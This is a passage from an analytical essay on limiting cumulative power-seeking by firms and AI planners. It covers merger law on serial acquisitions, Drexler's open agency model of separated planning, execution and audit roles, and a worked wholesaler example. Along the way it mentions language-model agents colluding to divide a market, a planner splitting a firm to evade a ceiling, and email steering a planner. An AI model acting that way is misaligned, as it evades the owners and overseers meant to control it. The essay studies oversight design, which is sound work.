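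A five-task mandate is right on the borderline, so even a small chance of renewal makes expanding worthwhile. A shorter mandate leaves room for some chance of renewal. If a mandate covers four tasks and has a probability p of one renewal for four more, expanding on the first task benefits 3 + 4p later tasks on average. Expanding is worthwhile only if that number is more than four, which requires p to be above 25%. The planner's choice depends on how likely it thinks renewal is, so a yearly vote that always passes is nearly the same as no vote.

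The end date also has less effect on an owner who decides whether to renew. An owner who fully intends to renew will plan for ten tasks regardless of the date. The end date does restrain an AI planner that gets credit only for output within its own mandate, and it restrains the owner if someone else decides on renewal.

Neither calculation quite fits the wholesaler, whose owner wants the holdings themselves and would expand until the last task. The end date stops this expansion only if someone then refuses to renew the sequence. The ceiling still works as calculated, but it now denies the owner the additional holdings they want. A sensible compromise might be to renew earning tasks automatically and require a new decision for each expansion.

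### How the law treats a run of small deals

Competition authorities have long faced this problem, because a firm can buy up a market one small rival at a time. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice enforce it, and in December 2023 they published new Merger Guidelines, which describe how they review deals but don't bind the courts.

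Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 8*, when a firm makes several acquisitions in the same or related lines of business, the agencies may judge the series by its cumulative effect. They look at the firm's history, including failed deals and deals in other markets, and at documents about its plans. A partner who reviews the wholesaler's purchases could use the same two kinds of evidence. Offers that rivals turned down count too, since they show what the owner was trying to do.

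In the February 2025 memo *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), the FTC's chairman told staff to keep using the guidelines. But the agencies haven't used the rule on series against the companies that prompted much of the concern. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, Snyder (2026) found 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft initiated between January 2024 and June 2026. The agencies challenged none of them, singly or as a series, although Snyder thinks eight AI-related deals by Alphabet gave them a clear opportunity.

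Several features of the law make this less surprising:

- Guideline 8 doesn't define where a series begins or ends, or which deals belong to it, and no court has established how to judge one.
- Buyers generally have to notify the agencies in advance only above a certain value, currently $133.9 million. The agencies can challenge smaller deals, but they have to find out about them first.
- Some buyers hire a company's staff and license its technology without buying any shares. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, worth about $650 million, took this form, which put it outside the notification rule.

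Snyder puts most weight on a different problem, the lack of evidence. When a company proposes a purchase, the harm lies in the future and may depend on conditions that nobody can yet observe. The agencies have kept bringing monopolization cases on similar theories because those cases can draw on a record of years of conduct. Snyder thinks the agencies could have challenged the Alphabet series, but nobody tried, so this view is untested. Still, the point about evidence is a good reason for a small firm to start its record of carry-over with the first purchase rather than the ninth.

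The clearest American case about a series of purchases is the FTC's 2023 suit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners. The FTC alleged that the company had bought nearly every large anaesthesia practice in Texas over a decade, raising what Texans paid by tens of millions of dollars a year. The agency filed the suit three months before it published the final guidelines, so the case rests on the older statutes. The company maintained in *USAP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it had strong defenses and had operated responsibly.

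The FTC also sued Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that, according to the complaint, had founded the company to buy up practices. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the claims against the company go ahead but dismissed Welsh Carson. By the time of the suit, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, Welsh Carson owned 23% of the company through one fund and appointed two of its 14 directors. The judge would not treat a minority investor's profits and shares as a continuing violation. The company still owned the practices and charged the high prices, so the suit against it continued without the firm that had allegedly planned the sequence of acquisitions.

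Welsh Carson eventually accepted a limit. Fierce Healthcare's *FTC reaches tentative deal in anesthesiology 'roll-up scheme' litigation* reports that an FTC order from May 2025 requires it to restrict its role in the company and to tell the FTC about upcoming investments in anaesthesia or other hospital-based physician practices. The FTC will therefore know about the earlier deals when it learns of each new one.

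The company itself reached a preliminary settlement in April 2026, with confidential terms. In a joint motion, the FTC (2026) and the company asked for 180 days to carry it out, and the FTC kept the right to resume the suit if the company failed to do so. The court's *Order on Motion for Stay* (2026) paused the case until November 18, 2026. No trial has decided whether the series of acquisitions was illegal. A separate private suit over the same acquisitions is still at the evidence-gathering stage. *Antitrust case against USAP paused amid settlement talks* (Becker's ASC) gives its trial date as January 2028, 16 years after the company's founding.

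US law has a much simpler rule for shares in listed companies. Under Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who comes to own more than 5% of a class of a company's voting shares must disclose the stake, and an investor who may seek control must also disclose their plans. People who act together count as one owner. Somebody who buys 1% a month only has to file after the sixth purchase, even though it is no bigger than the first. Because the rule depends on the total stake, nobody has to prove that the purchases form a series or that they do any harm.

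The wholesaler's partners could copy this rule more easily than they could copy Guideline 8. For example, the owner might have to tell the partners and the bank as soon as the firm's share of regional sales passes 30%, however it got there.

### Separate bodies to propose, choose, act and audit

No regulator will watch a regional wholesaler every week, so most of the limits have to come from how the firm organises its own decisions. Drexler, who made the original case for bounded services, later proposed a structure for this, the *open agency model*. It is "open" because the plans sit outside any single AI system, where other systems and people can inspect them. The work goes through four stages:

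1. Several AI models propose different plans in response to a request, and people discard most of them.
2. People choose a plan, while other AI systems criticise the options and explain the trade-offs.
3. Various agents carry out the plan as bounded tasks with budgets and schedules.
4. Independent monitors assess the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler recommends this for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but not for quick work such as driving, where one system can reasonably do everything. He notes that the model describes roles, so a single very capable AI could in principle fill all of them. The two agents in Anthropic's office shop seemed to share blind spots, which is a reason not to give one AI every role.

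Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* puts more weight on differences between the parts. Competing planners, critics and monitors have little reason to collude because their jobs are opposed, so the structure can be trustworthy even if some parts aren't. The title of a January 2025 essay on Drexler's site *AI Prospects* sums up the idea as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

Opposed jobs may not be enough. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite experiments in which language-model agents in simulated markets divided up the trade among themselves without being told to. Each agent pursued the goal it had been given, so an audit of any single agent would have missed the problem. They propose written rules for the whole group, covering who may act, what monitors can observe, the penalties for violations and how evidence is reviewed. Their paper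 is theoretical, so it is unclear how well such rules would restrain a firm's agents, but the rules would at least apply to the group's combined behavior, where the problem arose.

The bigger difficulty at the wholesaler is the owner. Drexler's structure protects well against an AI system with secret plans of its own, because no system both makes the plan and carries it out. But if the owner requests the plans, picks one, sets the budgets and hires the auditor, all four bodies serve the owner's aim. The critics, for example, would improve the offer for the ninth rival. Drexler accepts that dangerous agents may be "under human direction", and that preventing them may take a degree of coordination that people find hard to achieve.

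So separating the roles limits the owner only if someone the owner can't overrule holds one of them. The partners could take over choosing purchases, or the bank could appoint the auditor. Either would limit the firm more than a third planning model would.

### Refusing, splitting and falling behind

An owner can refuse a limit on the whole sequence, and can later lift any limit it set alone. A limit is more likely to last when someone can offer the owner something in return. The wholesaler needs a loan for its purchases, and lenders often attach conditions on further borrowing, so the bank could insist on a ceiling. The richest firms are the hardest to limit because they have enough cash to do without a lender.

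An owner can easily get around a ceiling by splitting the work. Suppose the owner divides the firm into two companies with holdings of 50 each, and the ceiling of 200 applies to each company. Over ten tasks each, both companies expand five times and reach 153, well under the ceiling. Together they hold 305 and produce 381 units, the same as with no limit. The owner has to run two parallel series of ten smaller tasks, which is easy with agents. The 5% disclosure rule avoids this problem by counting people who act together as one owner. A ceiling needs the same clause, and the clause should also cover agents, because a planner might open the second company on its own.

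The threat from rivals without limits is a more serious objection, because the owner can raise it in good faith. After ten tasks an unlimited rival holds 305 and the limited firm 195. If both plan for 20 tasks, the rival reaches about 2,800. An owner who aims to stay the largest can't accept that, and an owner who only wants to survive might not either. Drexler's own forecast supports the objection. He expects AI to work around obstacles by, among other things, "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely", and a firm whose four bodies meet once a month could well be one of those organisations.

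Drexler answers that parties have less reason to compete when the total grows enormously. He assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount (*logarithmic utility*). If two parties each hold half of something that could grow a thousandfold, keeping half of the larger total is worth ln(1,000) = 6.9 to a party, and capturing 90% of it is worth ln(1,800) = 7.5. If a failed attempt to capture 90% would leave a party where it started, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 8%, so cooperation looks attractive.

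The argument barely applies to the wholesaler, because its region won't buy a thousand times as many pumps. It also fails for owners who want to be the largest, because 90% and 50% are very different results for them. For these owners, the limit has to cover their rivals too, through merger law or an industry rule, or be narrow enough that a firm can keep it and stay in business. A limit on buying rivals is narrow enough, but a limit on repricing goods isn't.

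### The wholesaler, judged twice

The owner's accountant now has to judge two arrangements. In one, the owner approves each task, as in the first week. In the other, a planning program has the objective "stay the largest" and a mandate to start any task that costs up to $200. The mandate lasts 30 days and renews automatically.

| Check | Owner approves each task | AI chooses under the mandate |
|---|---|---|
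| Task limits and carry-over | No limit on what agents may promise; the repricing program never expires; 20 spare accounts | The same gaps, in every brief the planner writes |
| One agent? | Yes, since the tasks would change if the owner retired | Yes, but the tasks might not change if the owner retired |
| Does the goal reward power? | Yes, within limits the owner never wrote down | Yes, without those limits |
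| Speed, with one-hour tasks | About 42 tasks a month, costing up to $8,400 | Up to 720 tasks a month, costing up to $144,000 |
| Quality of checking | Good on supplier terms, doubtful on software | No check before a task starts |
| Who picks the next task? | The owner | The planner, which any supplier's email can influence |
| Limit on the whole | The owner's time and the bank's conditions | The bank's conditions, for purchases only |

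**With the owner approving each task, the sequence is an open-ended pursuit of power, and the accountant should let it continue with changes.** The six bounded jobs do add up to something unbounded, because the owner's goal has no end and each job leaves material for the next. But the owner supplies the goal, the pace is one that the bank and the partners can follow, and customers still have other wholesalers to turn to. The changes are modest:

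- Agents may not commit the firm to anything without a signature from the owner.
- The repricing program gets an end date, and someone closes the spare accounts.
- The third purchase of a rival needs a vote of the partners, and companies the owner controls elsewhere count towards the total.

The accountant should look again if the owner lets the bookkeeper go or refuses the vote. Refusing the vote would be more worrying than any of the six tasks.

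**When the AI chooses the tasks, the accountant should not let the arrangement run as it stands.** This holds even if the planner has no bad intentions and isn't very capable, because the sequence continues without anybody deciding that it should, and nobody could read the briefs for 720 tasks a month. The planner can't buy a company for $200, so the owner would still have to sign and the bank would still have to lend, which is a real safeguard. But the planner could find the target, work out how long its cash will last, win over its suppliers and draft the offer before anybody heard of it. The owner would then see one finished proposal with months of preparation behind it.

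A narrower mandate would keep most of the convenience. The planner could reprice and restock within fixed limits, with a total monthly budget that sales don't refill. It would ask a person before any contract, loan, new account or approach to a rival. The mandate would lapse after 30 days unless a partner who hadn't chosen the tasks read a sample of them and renewed it. The planner's objective would be something like "keep the shelves stocked and the margin above 8%", so that it no longer pursued the owner's larger aim on its own. The owner would again have to order each step towards buying a rival, and the accountant could judge this arrangement as leniently as the first.
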